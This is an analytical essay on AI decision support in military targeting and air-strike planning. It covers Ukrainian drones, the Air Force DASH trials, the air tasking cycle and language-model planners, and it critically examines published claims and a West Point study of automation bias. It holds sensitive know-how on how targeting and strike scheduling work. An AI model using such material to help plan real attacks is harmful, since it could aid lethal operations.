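James Johnson uses Boyd's loop to reach a similar conclusion in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). He concentrates on the orienting step, in which people draw on experience, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of what they observe. He doubts that machine learning can do this reliably in war, where situations are often new. He also argues that AI confined to tactical tasks will still have wider effects, since many fast local decisions can change the course of a campaign.

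These arguments make a good case that someone must exercise judgment, but they don't establish that the lieutenant will. A general could fix the value of every type of target in advance and send the list to all units. Human judgment would then be as important as Goldfarb and Lindsay say, but headquarters would exercise nearly all of it. Whether junior officers keep any initiative depends on whether their superiors let them change the target values.

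### Why drone makers leave the target to a person

Ukrainian companies could automate more of the attack than they do. The press report *Ukranian Drones* states that no publicly known drone in the war combines every step of a mission under AI control, although the company X-Drone has trained software to hunt for and identify stationary targets. Drones under full human control remain far more common. Ukrainian units use software from Swarmer, an American start-up, that lets a group of drones determine which attacks first and when. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* reports that a person still chooses the target.

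Drone crews' experience gives makers a practical reason for this limit. Many drones offer "pixel lock", which follows a target that the pilot has already selected and can finish the attack if jamming cuts the video. One commander told Watling that it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets, and that his pilots would never use it while they had a picture. It works better on objects with a regular outline, such as antennas and air-defence systems. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often preferred to steer by hand, partly because the software can lock on to the wrong feature. Letting the drone choose its own target would add another source of error to tracking that is already this unreliable.

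Telling friend from enemy is harder still. The command-post screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw used an orange frame for objects that could belong to either side. Watling met a Ukrainian platoon that had been fighting for more than a year in four captured Russian tanks. Software that attacked anything shaped like a Russian tank would attack this platoon too, whereas an officer with access to Delta could check which side was using the tanks.

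## US Air Force trials: choosing among machine-made plans

While Ukrainian officers using Delta mostly decide about one object at a time, an air battle manager, who directs aircraft during a mission, often has to put together a package of forces. Captain Steven Mohan explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that one task may need two weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. He said that finding them all "is a very slow process".

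In 2025 the US Air Force began testing whether software could do this faster, in two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and military programmers wrote small programs, and battle managers tried them on simulated problems. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH (the M stands for "multi"), combined several of the programs. The software drafts plans in seconds, so battle managers write fewer plans and spend more time comparing and checking the software's.

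### From a target to a plan in three steps

The trials follow an Air Force scheme, the Transformational Model, which divides command into 52 separate decisions. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each of the three trials in 2025 took one of these decisions, and MASH linked the same three in a chain. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official release, gives the definitions:

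- Perceive actionable entity: the software recommends what could be done about a target. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, describes this step more simply as identifying and categorising objects.
- Match effectors: for each possible action, the software ranks the forces best suited to carry it out.
- Generate battle courses of action: the software adds the support that each match needs from start to finish, such as refuelling aircraft or jamming.

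In an invented example, the object is an enemy radar. The first program suggests striking it, jamming it or watching it. The second finds four suitable forces for each action, making 12 combinations, and the third works out five routes for each combination. If the screen shows only the ten best of these 60 plans, the software has dropped 50 before the battle manager sees any.

Errors also pass down the chain. If each program were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A good score on one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole chain is reliable.

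### The published results

| Trial | Task | Software teams | Time | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about an object | 5 | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | No percentage; software errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | People about 16 minutes, software about 8 seconds | People 3, software 10 | About 70% for one tool |
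| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a full course of action | 7 | People about 19 minutes, software under 1 minute | Not published | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 7 | One captain's account only | Not published | Not published |

In each trial, one team consisted of Air Force programmers and the others came from companies, which the Air Force has not named.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with new software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, so the number of valid solutions per problem rose by a factor of less than 1.5. Because crews always used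 the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Reported speed figures for DASH 2 differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options than people produced. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, told reporters that people produced three plans in 16 minutes and the software produced ten in eight seconds. By that count, the software finished 120 times faster but offered only about three times as many options. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were "sixteen-fold faster", and an airman who took part put the unaided time at about ten minutes. The officials may have been measuring different things. In all the accounts, drafting time fell from minutes to seconds.

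The clearest comparison of quality comes from DASH 3, which also included British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", against 97 per cent for the best tool. This compares the best of seven software teams with human performance in general, and the release gives no scores for the other six tools or the best human crew.

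The only timing from MASH is a participant's account. Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that a week earlier one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed "five or six", or roughly one every 8 to 12 minutes. Sochia did not say how many of the results were workable, and the team had had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends resembled those of the earlier trials.

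### Plans that would not have worked

A few days after the favourable release on DASH 2, General Claude was more cautious about the same trial. Claude said the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude's example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon despite cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch.

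The official release and the general can both be right. The release states that the software was about as accurate as people, but people may not have been very accurate. It also reports that one change to an algorithm "would have raised" a tool's valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This means that about three in ten recommendations from the version battle managers used were invalid.

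Henley reports that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, as closed airfields or delays. Software can plan around a closed airfield without any information about how cloud affects an infrared sensor, so the 97 per cent figure does not show that developers had solved the problem of plans that use infrared weapons in cloud. The organisers observed no hallucinations (invented facts) in DASH 3, but such a plan fails by leaving out the effect of cloud, and it can do so even when every fact it states is correct.

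The human score of 48 per cent came from people whom the organisers had deliberately taken outside their normal training and put under stress, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

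The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. Its 97 per cent result therefore relied on a good deal of human preparation. In a real campaign, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance or the weapons data changed. The trial is good evidence that software copes better than people with a large amount of unfamiliar written data, but much weaker evidence about experienced crews doing familiar work.

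### Who judged the plans

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, and an assessment team compared the two runs in DASH 1. None of the releases names the people who scored individual plans, defines "viable" or "tactically valid", or states whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew may have been stricter or more lenient with those plans.

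The number of plans behind each percentage is also unpublished. If 48 per cent of plans were workable, the usual margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way for a sample of 25 plans and about 3 for a sample of 1,000.

In MASH the battle managers were officially "expert evaluators", and the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, and Henley reports that the plans became more numerous and better in the second week. But the evaluators had helped to shape what they were evaluating, so their scores are weak independent evidence. The companies also hope to sell to the Air Force, and nearly all the published figures come from officers running the programme.

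The software may also have performed worse because the teams wrote much of the code within two weeks and used unclassified approximations of the real data. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, but the results may understate what a longer project could achieve.

### How long it takes to compare ten plans or thirty

Ohlund told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, that the trials grew out of a worry that the military was getting better at delivering data to its operators but there might be a limit to how much they could absorb. Software that turns the data into plans relieves this problem, but operators also have to read the plans.

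Checking time grows in proportion to the number of plans:

total time = drafting time + number of plans × time to check each

According to General Claude's figures for DASH 2, people needed 16 minutes to write three plans, and software needed 8 seconds to write ten. The software therefore saved 15 minutes and 52 seconds, or 95 seconds for each of its ten plans. If a battle manager spends longer than that checking each plan, checking all ten takes more time than the software saved. With thirty plans, written at the same rate, the limit falls to 31 seconds per plan.

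| Time to check one plan | Ten plans | Thirty plans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The calculation is slightly biased against the software because it omits the time needed to check human plans, which should be checked too. If the three human plans received the same check, the break-even point would rise to 2 minutes 16 seconds per plan for ten machine plans and 35 seconds for thirty.

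The Air Force has not published how long it takes to check a plan properly. Ohlund listed five factors that the DASH 3 software considered: risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. A battle manager who spent 20 seconds on each factor would need 100 seconds to check one plan and nearly 17 minutes to check ten, longer than people took to write three plans from scratch.

Choosing the best plan by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten plans and 435 for thirty. A battle manager who keeps the better of two plans and compares it with the next needs only 9 or 29, but may reject a plan early for a weakness that all the plans turn out to share.

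A much quicker method is to start at the top of the software's ranking and stop at the first plan that works. If 70 per cent of plans are workable and the errors are independent, this takes 1.4 checks on average, or about two and a half minutes at 100 seconds each. This keeps most of the time saved in drafting. However, the battle manager accepts a workable plan without comparing it with the others, so the ranking largely determines the choice, as it can in Maven. The errors may also not be independent. If the software has not accounted for cloud cover, every plan on the list that relies on infrared fails for the same reason.

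A battle manager can also repair a machine-made plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical before DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Humans in DASH 2 took 5 minutes 20 seconds per plan, so at that pace finishing the last fifth would take about a minute. It would take longer if that fifth contained the hardest part, such as noticing what the software had left out.

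The trials suggest that checking the plans did not use up all the time saved in drafting them. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 was for people and software together, and Sochia's team also worked much faster overall. But both gains are far smaller than the 120-fold gain in drafting, which suggests that human work now takes up most of the remaining time. The gains also don't show how carefully anyone checked the plans. If a crew cut a 16-minute task to a seventh and looked at ten plans, each plan would get less than 14 seconds.

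Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could review that many, since one person spending 30 seconds on each solution would need at least 50 hours to get through one company's output. Ohlund said that the software could rank its recommendations by the commander's intent, the written statement of what the commander wants to achieve. Most of the selection then depends on how a programmer has turned that statement into a score.

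### Options outside the battle manager's experience

A long list of plans is useful if it includes a good option that a person would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that a reconnaissance aircraft was the obvious choice for investigating a target, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Ohlund said that keeping alternatives ready also helps if the situation changes, since a bomber may be able to approach from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting forces.

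Mucheberger also admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. This is a serious problem for human review, because battle managers are least able to check the plans that add most to their own ideas. Some of the DASH 2 tools displayed the reasons for their plans, but a battle manager who doesn't know how a satellite sensor behaves in bad weather may not notice that those reasons omit the weather.

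Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, proposed keeping the software's tasks narrow. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then check the results against "a fairly good intuition" of what they should look like. The trials have since moved towards broader tasks. MASH linked three programs from different companies in each simulation and covered air, space, cyber, sea and land.

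An air battle manager lacks the authority to order a cyber or space operation, so Ohlund wants the software to help prepare a "menu of decisions" for the general who can order one. The general would choose among options that software had composed and a battle manager had checked. Nobody has to answer for a bad choice in a simulation, so the trials did not test who would take responsibility for an unworkable plan.

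Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) says the task was to recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action. The scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the simulation, according to Henley in the same release. The organisers showed crews and companies measurements of each run as it happened, but the release contains no figures for speed or workability. Ohlund said the aim was now to give people ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". On such problems, judges can still reject a plan that runs out of fuel, but two competent officers may disagree about which workable plan is best.

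## The 72-hour air tasking cycle: planning a day of air strikes

Battle managers in the Air Force trials worked on one simulated problem at a time, spending minutes on each. A headquarters planning a day of air strikes normally starts three days ahead, because it has to divide the same aircraft, crews and tankers among hundreds of targets. American forces call this process the joint air tasking cycle. It produces the air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period with its target, aircraft, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times.

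According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, most air planning passes from the operational level to the tactical through this cycle. It turns a campaign's aims into instructions for pilots. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the timetable to the Vietnam War. One of them saw it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even when everything went well, a strike came three or four days after headquarters issued the guidance for it.

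### From guidance to orders

The joint force commander and a subordinate air commander make the main decisions. The air commander runs the aircraft that the services make available. The hours below count back from the start of the day of strikes, following the timeline in the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018). The air operations manual, *JP 3-30*, calls 72 hours "fairly standard" and sets out who approves what.

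| Hours before execution | Work | Commander's decision | When it becomes hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Guidance | The joint force commander sets priorities and divides the air effort among them | About hour 36, when the services report which aircraft they can offer |
| 60 to 36 | Target development | The joint force commander, or a board acting for that officer, approves a ranked target list | Hour 36, when the list closes |
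| 48 to 18 | Weapons and aircraft | The air commander approves the attack plan, at about hour 24 | From approval, because a change to one mission affects others |
| 18 to 12 | Orders | No new choice of targets; staff turn the plan into orders | Hour 12, when the order goes out and units rely on it |
| The 24 hours from hour 0 | Execution | The air commander may redirect aircraft | At take-off for the weapons on board, at release for the strike |

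The joint force commander's guidance is the most general decision. Suppose it gives 50 per cent of the air effort to attacking missile launchers, 30 per cent to supporting ground troops and 20 per cent to destroying air defences. This split roughly determines how many launchers aircraft can attack, even though no one has chosen specific launchers yet. The air commander then converts the percentages into numbers of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

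During target development, staff rank the targets that the services nominate and draw a "cut line" where they expect to run out of aircraft. If the services nominate 300 targets and the staff expect to reach 220, the 80 lowest-ranked targets fall below the line, although nobody has judged them unlawful or unimportant. Like a threshold on a score, the cut line settles many cases at once, but its position depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs rather than on evidence about the targets.

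Planners start matching weapons to the draft list 12 hours before it closes. Squadrons cannot know exactly what they will have ready on the day, so they usually promise a fixed number of sorties with a general-purpose weapons load. Planners assign these sorties to targets and contact a squadron when a target needs something special. They then add escorts, jamming aircraft, surveillance and tankers. They often cannot give every target its best match, so they rework the plan until it fits the available forces.

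### A target that arrives six hours late

In an invented example, the day of strikes begins at 06:00 on Thursday, so the target list closed at 18:00 on Tuesday. At midnight, 30 hours before execution, the joint force commander learns that enemy reinforcements are approaching a bridge. The staff have a complete file on the bridge and had planned to strike it the following week, but the commander now wants it destroyed on Thursday.

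Headquarters usually has five orders under way at once, including the one in progress and the one under assessment, according to the U.S. Air Force's manual for air operations centres, *AFMAN13-1AOCV3* (2024). At midnight, the bridge could still be added to the orders for three future days, though more easily for some than for others.

| Order for | Hours until it starts | State of planning | Can it include the bridge? |
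|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 30 | Target list closed six hours ago | Only as a late change |
| Friday | 54 | Target list open, guidance settled six hours ago | Yes, if the guidance already covers bridges |
| Saturday | 78 | Guidance starts in six hours | Yes, even if it requires new priorities |

Missing the list by six hours delays the strike on the bridge by one day. The delay is longer if the reinforcements have changed the campaign's priorities, because Friday's guidance has also closed. In that case, the strike comes between 78 and 102 hours after the commander's decision, which matches the three or four days that annoyed General Franks.

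*JP 3-30* lets the services submit critical changes to Thursday's targets until the last stages of preparing the order, but the aircraft for these changes have to come from other missions. If planners take two jets from an attack on a fuel depot, the jets may need a different tanker. Moving that tanker may leave four other aircraft without fuel, which may force further changes to the plan. Staff can work through one such change by hand, and perhaps a few more.

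Otherwise the bridge becomes a dynamic target on Thursday. The air commander can send one of the few aircraft on alert or divert one already flying. *JP 3-30* warns that a diverted aircraft needs weapons and fuses suited to the new target, and a general-purpose load may not bring down a bridge. The air commander may also delegate the power to divert aircraft to an officer on the ground or in a control aircraft. A much more junior officer can therefore take aircraft away from a target that took a day to develop and needed the joint force commander's approval. That officer must report the change to the operations centre.

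The dynamic route works for one bridge but not for 40 targets. If each target needs two aircraft, and 12 aircraft on alert can each fly twice that day, they can attack 12 of the 40. The other 28 need 56 sorties, which have to be taken from missions in the existing plan, so each new strike cancels or weakens an old one. According to *JP 3-60*, the officer running the operations centre should know for every diversion whether the aircraft will need refuelling or help against air defences, and should recommend which target to defer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the dynamic route cannot handle dozens of targets that arrive with 24 to 48 hours' notice, and that the deliberate route is too slow for them.

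The same timetable delays the response to a missed target. If a strike fails at noon on Thursday, a detailed damage report is ready four to six hours after the information arrives. By then Friday's list has been closed for almost a day, and Saturday's is about to close at 18:00. Unless somebody diverts an aircraft, the second attempt comes on Saturday at the earliest.

### The CSET proposal

In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed using AI decision support to shorten this process. They say the system they describe does not exist, although parts of it may be in development. The proposal covers target development, allocation and orders, and leaves guidance to a later paper.

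For target development, one shared database would replace the spreadsheets and slides that staff copy between headquarters. Experienced planners would still choose the weapons, because the software is unlikely to do this reliably, but it would show them which aircraft, crews and fuel are available. Allocation is the most promising stage to automate. Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS already use algorithms to assign parcels to vehicles and rework the schedule when an urgent parcel arrives. Similar software could draft an attack plan in minutes and show planners what they would have to change to fit the bridge in. It could then write the orders almost automatically.

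For the bridge to make Thursday's list, the list would have to stay open until 30 hours before execution. It currently closes 36 hours before, which leaves 18 hours to finish the allocation, 6 to produce the orders and 12 before execution begins. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, could take "a few", including human review. If it took 4, the list could close 22 hours before execution, late enough to include the bridge. If staff also approved the orders in 2 hours instead of 6, the list could close 18 hours before execution, and units would still have their 12 hours with the finished order.

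Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also write that the system would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure matches the sum of the three stages' lengths (24, 30 and 6 hours), but the sum counts a 12-hour overlap twice. Together, the stages run from hour 60 to hour 12, which is 48 hours. The proposal doesn't give a new length for the whole cycle.

The expected gains are estimated by analogy, since nobody has tested the system. For target development, the analogy is Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps, where there is little evidence that it saved staff. The estimate of current allocation times comes from a 2005 Air Force thesis, though the 2024 manual keeps the same timeline. Parcel delivery is a good model for assigning hundreds of loads to vehicles, but a weaker one for strikes that depend on each other. For example, a late jamming aircraft can expose a whole formation to missiles.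 Planners could add such dependencies to the software as constraints, which would make the problem harder to solve but not impossible.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect more trouble from data than from software. In their example, a target needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. The software cannot assign the mission without data showing that both pilots are qualified to fire that missile. This information may exist only in the squadron's own files, in which case a planner has to call and ask. Data on fuel stocks, weapons inventories and aircraft repairs present the same problem.

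Some units resist sharing these records because others might misread them or find mistakes. The Pentagon identified the problem in a major review twenty years ago and has issued instructions about it since, most recently in January 2026. It has made good progress on sharing intelligence and the locations of its own forces, but relatively little on sharing the everyday records that a schedule needs. Until that changes, a better algorithm would not help, because without records of the pilots' qualifications it would produce an attack plan that looks complete but that nobody can fly.

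The proposal has its own list of risks:

- Staff who leave more of their thinking to software may become worse at critical thinking.
- Automation bias may lead them to accept its mistakes.
- Leaders may respond to faster software by cutting the people and time available for hard judgments.
- Officers may check information against other sources less often, on the assumption that the software has done it.
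- The data may be incomplete, biased or unlike the data on which developers trained the system.
- The AI may fail in ways that neither it nor its users detect, sometimes while reporting high confidence.

The risk most closely tied to the proposal's purpose is a cut in the staff and time available for judgment. Because software would shorten the clerical work, a commander who sees a plan in minutes may wonder why the review still takes hours.

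### Delays that act as checks

Much of the 72 hours does not make anyone safer. When two headquarters keep separate copies of the target list, staff spend time reconciling them without adding any judgment about what to strike. Separate copies are also dangerous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that staff move to the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. A planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to it. A single up-to-date list would save time and reduce this danger.

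Other delays give someone time to find a mistake. Lawyers work with the strategy staff on the guidance at the start of the cycle, according to the U.S. Air Force manual. Individual strikes also need legal approval. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025), written by three members of US European Command's staff, includes this among the conditions for a strike, along with keeping track of the target, an acceptable estimate of collateral damage, and the right aircraft and munitions. Software can assemble the lawyer's file, but the lawyer still needs time to read it.

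The Air Force manual tells planners to match targets with surveillance that can verify them before the strike and assess the damage afterwards. A computer can request fresh imagery immediately, but collecting it takes time because a satellite or aircraft has to pass over the target.

Waiting adds a check only if someone reviews the target again; otherwise, the information gets older. Aircraft may strike at any time during the 24 hours of execution. If reviewers last examined a target when the list closed, 36 hours before execution began, their information is between 36 and 60 hours old when the strike happens. If the list closed 18 hours before execution, the information would be between 18 and 42 hours old.

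A shorter cycle can therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others. Suppose a report arrives at hour 24 that a warehouse on the list has become a clinic. Under the current timetable, the list closed 12 hours earlier, so staff must find and cancel the mission in a nearly finished plan. If the list closed at hour 18, they could remove the warehouse before anyone approved the final version.

Now suppose staff nominate the warehouse at hour 20, and the next satellite picture is due in 30 hours. Under the faster cycle, the target would go into that day's order, and aircraft could bomb it up to ten hours before the picture arrives. Under the current timetable, the warehouse would wait for the next day's order, and the picture would arrive 14 hours before the earliest strike. The slower timetable therefore protects the clinic, although nobody designed it to do so.

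A headquarters could keep this protection by making approval depend on completed checks rather than a deadline. For example, no target would stay in the plan without a lawyer's approval and a picture less than 24 hours old. The bridge, whose file is complete, could then move quickly while the warehouse waited. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that speeding up a process seldom helps much unless the duties of deciding, validating and overseeing change with it.

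If staffing stays the same, shortening target development leaves less time to review each target. Headquarters could use the hours saved during allocation for a longer review, but then the strikes would not happen any sooner.

### Language models as planning staff

In the CSET proposal, routing algorithms would do the scheduling, and language models would do only limited writing tasks, such as preparing versions of the orders that allies are allowed to read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reject the idea of one large model that "does it all" because it would probably invent facts. Other projects use language models for the planning itself, usually at a higher level than a day's air strikes.

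The best known is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. It supplies AI planning tools to the American commands for Europe and the Pacific. The contractor Scale AI advertises a guide to the project under the title *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The 36% figure is a vendor's claim in sponsored material. The advertisement omits how long the planning took before, how many plans the company compared, whether the time includes checking them, and any measure of their quality.

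Quinn and colleagues helped to modernise US European Command's headquarters and support the programme they describe. By April 2025 they had connected more than 150 live data sources in a system built mainly on Maven. They had also digitised the decision support matrix, a table of conditions that commanders use to see when a planned choice is due. Ten months earlier, officers had filled it in by hand on slides.

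Such a matrix is a set of standing rules. A hypothetical rule would recommend sending the airborne division if two enemy brigades reach the border and the airfield is open. Officers choose the conditions weeks ahead, and the software monitors them. Quinn and colleagues point out that a single strike has a handful of conditions, while committing a reserve force can have hundreds. A computer is well suited to tracking that many, but the commander may see only that all of them are met, and would need to reopen the matrix to check whether a condition written in peacetime still makes sense.

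The command planned to use AI for more than its existing tools could do. Quinn and colleagues wanted models to generate and test courses of action, and AI agents to warn officers when an assumption behind a plan stopped being true. These warnings would make human review easier, because plans often fail through assumptions that nobody has checked since planning began. They also wanted software to carry out follow-on tasks once a commander approved a plan, such as issuing orders to subordinate units and adjusting supplies. One approval would then release many orders, and officers would lose the chance to notice problems while drafting them.

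Evidence on how staff use machine-written plans comes mainly from exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a wargame set in the Pacific, one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on available resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, but one still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay". The team changed course so late that it nearly lost the game.

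Allocation is meant to catch this kind of error, since planners have to find an actual aircraft and tanker for every mission. A plan for a whole campaign may go much longer before anyone checks it against the available resources. The team's behaviour also shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees even after learning that it is wrong. Donovan's first plan became the starting point for everything the team did next, whereas some of the Air Force's tactical planning tools offered many options.

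In the other exercise, Army strategists in training wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply accept the model's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive. But they never considered Taiwan, and the model didn't prompt them to. An experienced instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports that conclusion, because the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students, who can reason about such situations, missed it too.

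Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models of late 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how well a current model would plan. The human reaction may outlast the technical fault, because a more reliable model, like a more reliable air-defence system, gives its users less practice at catching errors.

They advise planners to work on a problem themselves before consulting a model, and to see models fail in training before using one in operations. Working first delays a plan that software could supply at once, but it gives the staff ideas of their own to compare with that plan. The organisers of the Pacific game had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team turned to it anyway as soon as the rules allowed.

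## The West Point experiment: how people use machine advice under a time limit

The team that defended Donovan's flawed plan played a single game, and nobody knows how it would have done without the software. To learn how often people accept bad advice, researchers need to give many people the same task, some with good advice and some with bad. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point.

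The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Both groups also seemed to reject a lot of correct advice, but that result depends on how the researchers counted people who already had the right answer.

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft on the screen belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could use three features to identify it: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds.

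1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.
2. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification.
3. The participant saw a reminder of the first answer and kept it or changed it.

The last five rounds were harder. One of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm the answer by looking.

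The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it came from an AI or a human, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

Participants had a time limit for identifying the aircraft, but Kahn and colleagues mention none for the second answer. The experiment therefore tests how people use advice after a hurried look, which is easier than weighing the advice itself in a hurry.

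The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. They received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points, regardless of their answers. The public sample came from an earlier survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

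### Checking the denominators

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, and only when the adviser was an AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

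It would be natural to read the 3.9 per cent as the chance that a cadet who received wrong advice followed it. But the 516 rounds appear to include correct advice as well. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The same calculation for the public gives 1,560. Both results are close to the published totals, so the totals cannot cover wrong advice alone.

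If half the advice was wrong, cadets received wrong advice in about 258 rounds and followed it in 20, or 7.8 per cent. The public followed it in 143 of about 796, or 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues report nearly the same rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, in a separate analysis that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets still did much better than the public, but they followed wrong advice about one time in 12, twice the headline rate.

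The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues classed 229 of these as rejections. That would mean cadets rejected correct advice 89 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the public would be 90 per cent.

The likely explanation is that participants counted as "following" advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and made no change therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice.

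The published tables do not give the share of first answers that were right in these rounds, so the estimates below use practice scores as a rough substitute. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. The estimates assume that each group's first answers were as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice.

| Rounds with correct AI advice | Cadets | Public |
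|---|---|---|
| Total, assuming half of all advice was correct | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, then corrected | 29 | 78 |
| First answer wrong and kept | 30 | 304 |
| Share of wrong answers kept despite correct advice | 51% | 80% |

On these assumptions, cadets were better than the public at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues found no difference between the groups in rejecting correct advice. However, the estimate for cadets depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of their first answers. They kept about a quarter of their wrong answers if 85 per cent of their first answers were right, but about two-thirds if 65 per cent were right.

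The same problem affects the rounds with wrong advice, where a participant who was already wrong and stayed wrong seems to count as having correctly rejected bad advice. Only a participant who started with the right answer could be misled. Going by the practice scores, that was the case in about 199 rounds for cadets and 414 for the public. On that estimate, cadets followed the wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent, a wider gap than the published one.

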